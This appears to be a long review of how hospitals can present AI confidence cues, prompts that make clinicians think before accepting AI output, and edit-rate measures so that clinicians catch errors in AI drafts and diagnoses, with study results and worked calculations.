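A percentage lets the clinician decide how much doubt she will tolerate. She might accept 85% confidence for a routine rash but not for a suspected melanoma. However, a single number for a whole output does not show her where the problem might be, and it looks more precise than it usually is. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores may encourage clinicians to rely on AI too much, but offers no data on this.

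Traffic-light colours are quicker to read, but they depend on thresholds that the clinician didn't choose. If green starts at 90%, outputs with 89% and 91% confidence get different colours even though they are almost equally likely to be wrong. A hospital that uses colours should publish the thresholds and the measured accuracy of the outputs in each colour. It should also add a word or symbol to each colour for readers who can't tell red from green.

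Highlighted phrases are more useful in a long note, because they direct the doctor to something she can check, such as a dose. But they may also lead her to assume that the rest of the note is correct. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the AI scribe left it out, there is no phrase to highlight. Highlighting two doses might make this omission harder to notice, because the doctor could check both and feel that she has reviewed the note.

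Hedged wording, such as "possible pneumonia", needs no extra space on the screen, but doctors already hedge. A colleague who reads "possible pneumonia" in a note can't tell whether the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis or the software was unsure what she said. A statement without a hedge may also seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

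A list of possible diagnoses shows a clinician which alternatives to investigate if she doubts the first. Taylor and colleagues propose lists with a probability beside each condition. If a blood clot is second on the list at 25%, she can order a test for it. But a tidy list looks complete, even though the right diagnosis may not be on it. Long lists also take time to work through, and lists of diagnoses are of little use for checking a note.

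A link to the source passage makes checking faster, but it doesn't show how confident the AI is. If the link plays the recording, the doctor can click on "50 mg" and hear the patient say "fifteen". A link to the transcript would show her the same mistake. Links can also reassure people who never click on them. Hunton and colleagues point out that a model can cite appropriate sources without indicating how confident it is or which alternatives it considered.

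None of these displays handles omissions well, because they all start from text that the AI produced. A display could instead mark the parts of the conversation that the draft did not use. This would show the clinician an omitted mention of chest pain, along with the patient's remarks about parking. Most small talk does not belong in a note, so a developer would have to filter it out, and the filter could also remove the chest pain.

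Software can also withhold doubtful output. *Just how sure are you?* proposes showing a diagnostic suggestion only when the model is confident enough, because clinicians have to check every suggestion they see and a wrong one may mislead them. Withholding doubtful suggestions saves time, but clinicians may take the absence of a suggestion as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What clinicians did with the cues

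Few experiments have tested confidence cues on clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, the cue improved diagnostic performance overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* is one of several papers that recommend confidence cues without testing them.

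The most detailed results come from pharmacists. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to compare a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference picture and accept or reject the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI recommendation. For half of the pharmacists, the screen also showed a histogram of 50 predictions. Of the 100 bottles checked with AI help, 24 contained the wrong pills, and the AI's recommendation was wrong for 18.

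The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures for pharmacists working alone appear twice, because they had no recommendation to follow.

| What the AI recommended | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, and the pills were wrong | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject, but the pills were right | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
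| Accept, and the pills were right | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept, but the pills were wrong | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

When the AI recommended rejection, pharmacists with the histogram did better whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI correctly recommended acceptance, the histogram made them more suspicious, and they rejected more good bottles. Those cases were the most common, so overall accuracy with AI advice was slightly lower with the histogram (93.1%) than without the histogram (94.2%). Pharmacists working without the AI were 91.3% accurate.

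The bottom row matters most for safety because it covers the cases where the AI approved the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram acted as a safeguard. But each of the 15 pharmacists in a group saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions against 23, which is far too small to support that conclusion.

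The balance would also change in a real pharmacy, where far fewer than 24% of bottles contain the wrong pills. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If 15 of 1,000 bottles contained the wrong pills, the AI was nearly always right, and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, the histogram would help them catch less than one extra wrong bottle and lead them to reject about 50 more good ones. This may still be worthwhile because a second look at a bottle is quick, and pharmacists would probably become less suspicious if wrong pills were so rare. The extra false alarms would be much harder to justify if each one meant a scan or a biopsy.

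Using eye-tracking during the trial, Tsai and colleagues found that the histogram changed where pharmacists looked last. Pharmacists working alone looked last at the photograph of the filled bottle in 66.4% of trials. With the histogram, this fell to 24.4%, and in half of trials they looked last at the histogram. They spent slightly longer on the photograph when they had the histogram (a median of 0.92 seconds, against 0.80 without it), so they were not simply skipping the photograph.

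Pharmacists in the trial also received feedback that most clinicians don't get. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) explain that after each AI-assisted decision, the screen showed whether the decision had been correct. With the histogram, pharmacists' trust in the AI rose more after it approved the right drug and fell more after it approved the wrong one. This kind of feedback could teach people how much to rely on a confidence cue, but a doctor who signs a faulty note usually isn't told about the error.

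Rezaeian and colleagues studied 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists. The clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities, and finally with the suspected tumour marked as well. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, they agreed with it less (by 0.19 points on a five-point scale) and took longer to decide. This suggests that they responded to the cue, although low-confidence images were probably harder to read anyway.

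The paper's claim about high confidence is less well supported. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. But the increase in trust was not statistically significant, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The results also list a fall of 8.7 points for low-confidence images as not significant, which suggests that the two p-values may have been swapped. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison.

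In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses barely changed with the AI's displayed certainty. When they could see that certainty, their average confidence rating was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was not. When they couldn't see it, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. These ratings measure the clinicians' confidence, which may differ from their accuracy.

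Reviewers have interpreted another skin cancer study, by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites it as evidence that confidence scores improve diagnostic accuracy. Jackson and colleagues list it as one of two studies in which explainable AI, which they define broadly, made performance worse. They could both be right if different displays in the study had different effects. In that case, a hospital would have reason to test the exact display it plans to use.

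### When the AI is confident and wrong

A confidence cue can warn clinicians only about errors the AI makes with low confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after seeing an AI's prediction and uncertainty score. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty reduced the experts' confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but the paper reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The sample is tiny, but this result is unsurprising because there was little uncertainty to explain.

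Misplaced trust in AI can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment tested suggested ratings, not confidence cues, but a green mark that has been right for weeks could plausibly build the same kind of trust.

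Clinicians can't rely on their own confidence to notice these cases either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

Some clinicians instead rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had made a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's correct one in only 10.0% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis in 85.6% of cases. A high-confidence cue poses little risk to sceptical clinicians like these and might persuade them to accept more good advice. The same cue could worsen a trusting junior doctor's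 decisions, so an average result for a whole department may hide two opposite effects.

### When flags catch more errors than they cost

The clinic with 1,000 drafts a week can illustrate how these effects combine. Without any cue, its clinicians catch 15 of the 50 errors (30%). Suppose the scribe now flags 200 drafts that contain 30 of the errors. Clinicians read the flagged drafts more carefully and catch 60% of the errors in them, but they read the other 800 less carefully and catch only 20%.

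**Errors caught = (errors in flagged drafts × detection rate in flagged drafts) + (errors in unflagged drafts × detection rate in unflagged drafts)**

(30 × 0.60) + (20 × 0.20) = 22

The flags help, because the clinic catches seven more errors a week. Now suppose the flagged drafts contain only 15 of the errors, and that clinicians trust the absence of a flag so much that detection elsewhere falls to 10%:

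(15 × 0.60) + (35 × 0.10) = 12.5

The clinic now catches fewer errors than it did with no flags. The flags are still better than chance, since 200 drafts picked at random would contain about ten errors. Clinicians would also find real mistakes in flagged drafts every week, so the cue would seem to be working.

How many errors the flagged drafts must contain for the clinic to break even depends on how much clinicians relax. The table assumes clinicians catch 60% of the errors in flagged drafts.

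| Detection rate in unflagged drafts | Errors the flagged drafts must contain to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 of 50 |
| 10% | 20 of 50 |
| 0% | 25 of 50 |

If the flagged drafts contain at least half of the errors, the clinic catches as many errors as before even if nobody reads the other 800 drafts. Leaving those drafts unread would still be a bad policy, because every unflagged error would reach the record, including the types the cue is worst at detecting, such as omissions.

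Good flags would make review much more efficient. Spending an extra 60 seconds on each of the 200 flagged drafts would take the time of ten appointments a week, compared with 50 if clinicians did the same for every draft. If this caught the seven extra errors in the first calculation, each would take the time of about one and a half appointments to catch.

This benefit depends on clinicians continuing to take the flags seriously. Even with the better flags, 170 of the 200 flagged drafts contain no significant error, and a doctor who finds nothing wrong in six flagged notes may skim the seventh. If detection in flagged drafts fell from 60% to 45%, the clinic would catch 17.5 errors and lose most of the benefit.

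### Testing a cue before relying on it

To test a confidence cue, a hospital can first check the confidence values on its own cases, before showing those values to clinicians. It can then measure how the cue changes clinicians' review.

1. Collect recent outputs from the hospital's own patients. Ask two clinicians who cannot see the confidence values to mark each output as right or wrong against the recording or chart, including anything important that it leaves out.
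2. Group the outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. With 100 outputs in a group that is about 95% accurate, the result is uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way. It takes about 450 to reduce this to two. Check children, patients who use an interpreter and each specialty separately where numbers allow.
3. Choose a threshold for flags and count the errors on each side of it. A small sample of unflagged drafts can be very misleading. If reviewers check 200 of the 800 and find five errors, the best estimate for all 800 is 20, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 46.
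4. Show the cue to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Put planted errors in unflagged drafts for both halves, including some omissions, and compare the detection rates. To detect a fall from 30% to 20% reliably, the hospital needs roughly 290 planted errors in each half, and more if clinicians differ widely in how carefully they read.
5. Measure detection in flagged drafts as well, and record how many good outputs clinicians reject or change for no reason and how long they spend on flagged and unflagged drafts.
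6. Put the measured rates into the formula. If the flagged drafts contain 15 of the 50 errors and clinicians catch 60% of those, detection in unflagged drafts has to stay above about 17% for the cue to be worth having. If it falls lower, change the threshold or the display and test again, or remove the cue.

The hospital should repeat the first three steps whenever the vendor changes the model, because a threshold that separated good drafts from bad ones in the old version may not do so in the new one.

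## Making clinicians think before they accept

A confidence cue indicates how far a doctor should trust an AI's answer, but the answer may already have shaped what she looks for. Cognitive forcing requires her to do some of her own reasoning before she can accept the AI's output.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two common errors doctors make when combining evidence. Anchoring is sticking to a first impression despite later evidence against it. Premature closure is settling on a conclusion before considering all the necessary evidence. Both errors are much older than AI, but an AI's answer gives the doctor one more thing to anchor on. The remedies are also much older than AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to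 medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" made people stop and reconsider.

### Five kinds of prompt

| Prompt | What the clinician does | Habit it should interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Records her own diagnosis or decision before seeing the AI's | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Delay | Looks at the evidence for, say, 30 seconds before the AI's answer appears | Reading the answer before forming any view |
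| Question | States what finding would make the output wrong | Looking only for evidence that agrees |
| Critique or rival diagnosis | Reads an argument against the output, or another explanation for the same findings | Premature closure |
| Required reason | Writes down why she accepts the output | Accepting out of habit |

Judging first suits a diagnosis or a dose. It is less suitable for an ambient scribe, because a doctor who wrote her own note first would have no use for the draft. A clinic could ask her for something shorter. Before the draft appears, she could list the main complaint, any change of medicine and the plan, then check that all of them are in the note. For a patient's message, the software could show the message alone and ask how soon the patient needs help. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, two of the four faulty replies passed over an emergency. A doctor who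 had already answered "today" would have had a reason to question them. (Both designs are suggestions that would need testing.)

Whether to ask a question or supply a rival diagnosis depends on why doctors make mistakes. Sokol and colleagues attribute most diagnostic errors to poor judgement under pressure rather than missing knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, however, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much as cognitive biases, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. If a doctor has forgotten that a rare disease exists, asking her what else the patient might have will not help, but a rival diagnosis might. But the rival diagnosis also comes from an AI, so she then has two outputs to check.

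Requiring clinicians to give a reason can bias them toward accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. If only rejections need a reason, accepting is less work, and tired clinicians will accept more. If only acceptances need one, they may reject sound advice to avoid typing. Requiring a reason for both is fairer, but clinicians then have to type one every time.

### Early experiments outside medicine

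*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that many later studies of having people judge before they see an AI's suggestion build on. The 199 participants were Americans recruited online, not clinicians. For each photograph of a meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the simple designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

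When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People working without the AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

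When meals with right and wrong AI advice were counted together, the forcing designs did no better than the simple ones. This implies that the forcing designs made participants slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having participants judge first over making them wait 30 seconds.

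Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought. That would be a problem, since those people probably need prompting least. The study's data only partly support this warning. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove by 21 percentage points among people who enjoy demanding thought and by 17 among the rest.

Research on office work has concentrated on critiques. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) defines a "provocation" as a short text that criticises an AI suggestion or proposes an alternative. In the study, 24 spreadsheet users, again not clinicians, shortlisted charities for grants or films for a family evening, with an AI suggesting criteria. Half of them saw a yellow box beside each criterion containing a one- or two-sentence critique, for example that a detailed grant proposal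 does not guarantee a successful project.

Drosos and colleagues concluded from recordings and interviews that the critiques provoked critical thinking. But they found no statistically significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often users reflected aloud, or how much users trusted the AI. Neither task had a right answer, so the study cannot show whether critiques help users catch errors.

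The interviews are more useful for designing prompts. Users' reactions depended on the task's urgency and importance, their expertise, how responsible they felt for the result, and whether they could act on the critique. A doctor who reads "this patient also takes warfarin" knows what to check, but she can do little with "consider other causes".

Judging first had a more positive result in a study of trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainees at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, which was misleading in six. Half of the trainees who received advice chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, their odds of a correct final answer were 1.91 times those of trainees who saw the advice first (95% confidence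 interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 40% of the advice-first group's answers were correct, about 56% of the judge-first group's answers would be.

Both groups could review their answers, so a second look alone does not explain the difference. When the advice was sound, the trainees who judged first did slightly worse, but this could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13).

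### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that was getting worse. The 48 German-speaking participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, shown with a picture of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in testing.

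The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI's answer was always wrong. Judging each recording before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block the group that judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Each recording had only two possible answers, so every mistake in that block was an agreement with the AI. The group that judged first therefore ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer on 48% of the recordings, about as often as if they had guessed.

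The answers they gave about murmurs before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. In many cases, they answered correctly at first and then changed their answer after seeing the AI's.

Only six of the 48 (12.5%) said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed, and the share was no higher among those who had judged first.

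Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers had fallen by the third block, but trust in the AI had not fallen significantly until the fourth. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, so an early fall in trust would have been harder to detect.

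Deferring to the AI was also reasonable, given what participants believed about it. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and thinks that the AI is right about 96%. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and if their errors are independent:

**Chance that the AI is right = (0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%**

She should change her answer. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives 20%, and she should keep her answer. Judging first shows her that she and the AI disagree, but to decide whether to change her answer, she also needs to know how accurate the AI is now. One doctor hearing one patient at a time can't easily find that out.

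The experiment has several limits. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. None of the participants had a patient to examine or any other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. Most real faults would be subtler than a fall to 0% within 40 recordings. The two groups differed most in the last block, where the mismatched pictures make the result harder to interpret. The experiment is good evidence that judging first can't be relied on to reveal a failing AI, but weaker evidence about an AI that is only occasionally wrong.

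### Trials in which the AI was usually right

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. Eight judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's findings, and the other 11 saw the AI's findings immediately. The figures below cover the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute.

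| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 66% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. If they were real, whether judging first improved accuracy would depend on how often the AI was wrong:

**Change in accuracy = error rate × gain when the AI is wrong − (1 − error rate) × loss when the AI is right**

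For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, this gives 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 2, a loss of 1.7 percentage points. Judging first would break even only if the AI were wrong a third of the time. A hospital might still want clinicians to judge first, because accepting a dangerous AI error can be far worse than missing a minor finding. For that to be worthwhile at a 5% error rate, each error avoided would have to matter about ten times as much as each error introduced.

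The radiologists who judged first revised only about one in 20 of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians looking at photographs of the middle ear also judged first, but they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements. This usually helped. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

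In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy still rose only from 63% to 65% after they saw the advice, and it fell when the advice was wrong. Neither this study nor the ear study reports a comparison with clinicians who saw the AI's advice first, so they cannot show what difference the order made. The intensive care simulation cannot show this either, because every physician in it chose a dose first.

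In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that criticised physicians' reasoning. They randomised 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of each written case or after answering alone. The AI produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, and pointed out weaknesses in both. Physicians who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's response. Those who used it from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the group that used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

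This is encouraging for AI critiques, but it does not show that they help physicians catch errors. The AI alone scored about 90%, so a physician could improve by agreeing with it more often. The researchers planted no errors in its advice, and no group saw the AI's diagnoses without the option of a critique. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of the model found no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that the new design helped, but the physicians in the earlier trial had also used AI much less.

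The AI in this trial also anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. In the other group, where the AI had not seen the physicians' answers, its list fully matched theirs only 3% of the time. A second opinion that repeats the doctor's own is worse than none, because she will take it as confirmation. Software that asks for her judgement should generate the AI's answer before it receives hers, and keep it hidden until she has finished.

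*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that did include deliberate errors. Physicians who were given a confidence cue, made up of an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, scored 7.6 points higher than those who were not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This fits the calculation above, in which the doctor's difficulty was knowing when to doubt the AI rather than a failure to think.

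### Choosing which decisions to interrupt

Hospital prescribing systems have long warned clinicians about drug interactions and allergies. Many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient, so clinicians learn to dismiss them, including the few that matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. Prompts to think could fail in the same way, and perhaps sooner, because they require more effort than warnings do.

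In the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week, a prompt on every draft would interrupt the doctors over 19 sound drafts for each faulty one. At ten seconds each, the prompts would take about as long as eight appointments. If the clinic instead prompted only on 100 higher-risk drafts that contained 15 of the 50 errors, there would be fewer than six sound drafts for each faulty one and the prompts would take 17 minutes, but the doctors would get no prompt for the other 35 errors.

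Good candidates for a prompt are decisions that could do serious harm, are hard to reverse, and can be checked with evidence the clinician has. Examples include sending home a patient with chest pain, starting a blood thinner, and replying to a message that mentions a new symptom. If the clinician can't answer the prompt from the chart, the recording or the patient, it only delays her.

Prompts may help more with decisions that seem routine than with the gravest ones. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, veterinary radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were already putting more effort into the critical findings. The study was small and they did this analysis after seeing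 the main results, so it is weak evidence. Still, it suggests looking for places to add prompts among decisions that seem routine but can do harm, such as renewing a prescription after a patient's kidney function has worsened.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest prompts only in the small fraction of cases where software predicts they will improve the decision. This depends on accurate predictions, and clinicians may come to treat the absence of a prompt as approval, as they might a missing flag. Adding a few prompts at random would make their absence less reassuring.

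A hospital could also set a maximum number of prompts per clinic session and require anyone who wants to add one to remove an old one. Every few months, it should compare prompted outputs with similar unprompted ones to see whether clinicians corrected more errors in the prompted ones. Without this comparison, a low number of corrections is hard to interpret, since most outputs need none.

### Telling whether clinicians read the prompts

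A completed prompt is weak evidence that anyone thought about it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to judge first did not follow the instructions in every case, even with a member of the research team running the session. Doctors on a busy ward will probably take more shortcuts. Several signs can help a hospital notice:

- **Speed.** At an ordinary reading pace, a 40-word critique takes about ten seconds. A clinician who dismisses it in two has not read it, although one who takes ten may have been answering the phone.
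- **Repeated answers.** The same reason pasted into 30 records ("clinically appropriate", for example) shows that the box has become a formality.
- **Untouched defaults.** In the X-ray experiment, about three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at the preset 0%. Most findings really were absent, so the researchers could not tell a considered zero from a skipped question. A prompt should start blank.
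- **Matching errors.** If a clinician's "own" judgement agrees with the AI's even when the AI is wrong in an unusual way, she may have seen its answer first, perhaps in another window.

Planting errors can test more directly whether a prompt helps clinicians catch mistakes. If many clinicians click through the same prompt, the prompt is the most likely problem, and reprimanding them will mostly teach them to wait longer before clicking without checking more carefully.

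### Time, irritation and skill

Prompts added less time in experiments than one might expect. Physicians who judged first in Everett and colleagues' trial took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the analysis excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. The veterinary radiologists averaged around 190 seconds an image either way.

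Irritating clinicians may be a bigger problem than slowing them down. The radiologists who judged first were no slower, but they rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for helping them work faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%. Fogliato and colleagues think that it is tiresome to reopen a diagnosis one has just finished, and easy to disregard advice that arrives at that point. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that judges prompts by a satisfaction survey may therefore remove the ones that work, but if it ignores the survey, clinicians may stop using a helpful tool.

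A fixed delay would be particularly hard to justify on a ward. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 20 outputs a day adds up to ten minutes, and a doctor facing a blank screen will probably turn to another task instead of thinking about the patient.

Patients may prefer their doctor to form an opinion before looking at the AI's. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people reading about imaginary consultations were averse to a doctor using diagnostic AI unless the doctor formed an opinion first.

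Thinking before accepting AI advice may also help clinicians keep their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% after they had used it routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the period may explain some of the fall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent judgement may help preserve diagnostic skill, though diagnoses would take longer. Their experiment did not test this suggestion.

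If practice is the aim, clinicians do not need to form their own judgment first for every output. At 15 seconds each, doing so for 1,000 outputs a week would take 250 minutes, the time of 12 or 13 appointments, while doing so for one in ten would take 25 minutes. Trainees should probably do it more often, because they are still learning the skill that senior clinicians are trying to maintain. They also need to find out the patient's actual diagnosis later, since comparing their answer with the AI's teaches them only to imitate it.

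A department could test whether judging cases before seeing the AI's answer helps clinicians keep their diagnostic skill. It would ask a random half of its clinicians to do this for one case in ten, then after a year give everyone the same set of cases to diagnose without AI. If the two halves did equally well, the department could ask clinicians to judge first only for decisions where doing so catches errors.

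## Tracking how often clinicians change AI output

Confidence cues and prompts affect clinicians while they review a draft. A hospital can also measure the change rate afterwards, meaning how often clinicians change the AI's drafts. The software stores both the AI's text and the text the clinician signed, so a manager can compare them without giving clinicians extra work. However, the change rate is easy to calculate in misleading ways and even easier to misinterpret.

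### Five measures and their denominators

Suppose doctors at the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week never open 50 of them, and open another 70 but write their own text instead. They sign the other 880, editing 750 and leaving 130 as the AI wrote them. They correct a clinically significant error in 15 of the edited drafts, and for simplicity these are the only meaningful changes. Each of the five usual measures then has at least two reasonable values.

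| Measure | One way to calculate it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate (edited or rejected) | 870 of all 1,000 drafts = 87% | 750 of 880 signed drafts = 85% |
| Share rejected | 120 of all 1,000 drafts = 12% | 70 of 950 opened drafts = 7% |
| Share with a meaningful change | 15 of all 1,000 drafts = 1.5% | 15 of 750 edited drafts = 2% |
| Edit distance, for a 400-word draft cut to 150 words | 250 deleted words ÷ 400 words in the draft = 63% | 250 deleted words ÷ 150 words in the signed note = 167% |
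| Time from opening to signing | 1,760 minutes ÷ 880 signed drafts = 2 minutes | 35 minutes ÷ 130 unedited drafts = 16 seconds |

Edit distance is the number of words that the clinician inserted, deleted or replaced, usually divided by the length of the text. It helps to split the time measure, as in the last row, because an average of two minutes seems acceptable even though doctors signed 130 drafts too quickly to have read them. Few studies measure editing burden, according to *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, which gives a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft from simulation.

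In real use the denominator can matter much more than it does in the table. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies, mostly written in Dutch, over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft for 529 replies and from a blank page for the other 390. They used more than a tenth of the suggested text in 227 replies, which is 43% of the drafts they started from but only 25% of all the replies. A report that clinicians used 58% of drafts would be accurate, even though they used little or none of the AI's text in three quarters of replies.

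A measure can also miss the corrections that matter most. Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for Knowtex, report in *KnowBench* that clinicians accepted 97.99% of the draft text in more than a million notes written by the company's scribe. Their formula divides the number of draft words the clinician kept by the total number of words in the draft, so added words do not count. If a doctor adds a 20-word sentence about chest pain that a 300-word draft left out, her acceptance rate is still 100%. Another vendor's formula, used for UC Davis Health in California, divides all edits, including additions, by the length of the finished note. Under that formula, she changed about 6% of the note.

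Clinicians often add sentences to AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians’ Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with finished text in 62,811 sections of notes and found that clinicians had deleted 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced only 52,542. The researchers started with 98,311 sections and excluded those where the finished text was empty or the clinician's specialty was missing. Clinicians may have left some sections empty because they rejected the whole draft, so excluding these sections could leave some of the worst drafts out of the count.

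### What a low change rate can mean

A manager who sees few corrections may conclude that the AI is good or that the doctors have stopped reading. The rate alone cannot tell her which, because it combines the two:

**Share of outputs with a significant error corrected = error rate × detection rate**

A 4% change rate could come from an AI that makes errors in 5% of drafts and a reviewer who catches 80% of them, or from an AI that makes errors in 10% of drafts and a reviewer who catches 40%. The second reviewer misses errors in 6% of drafts, compared with 1% for the first.

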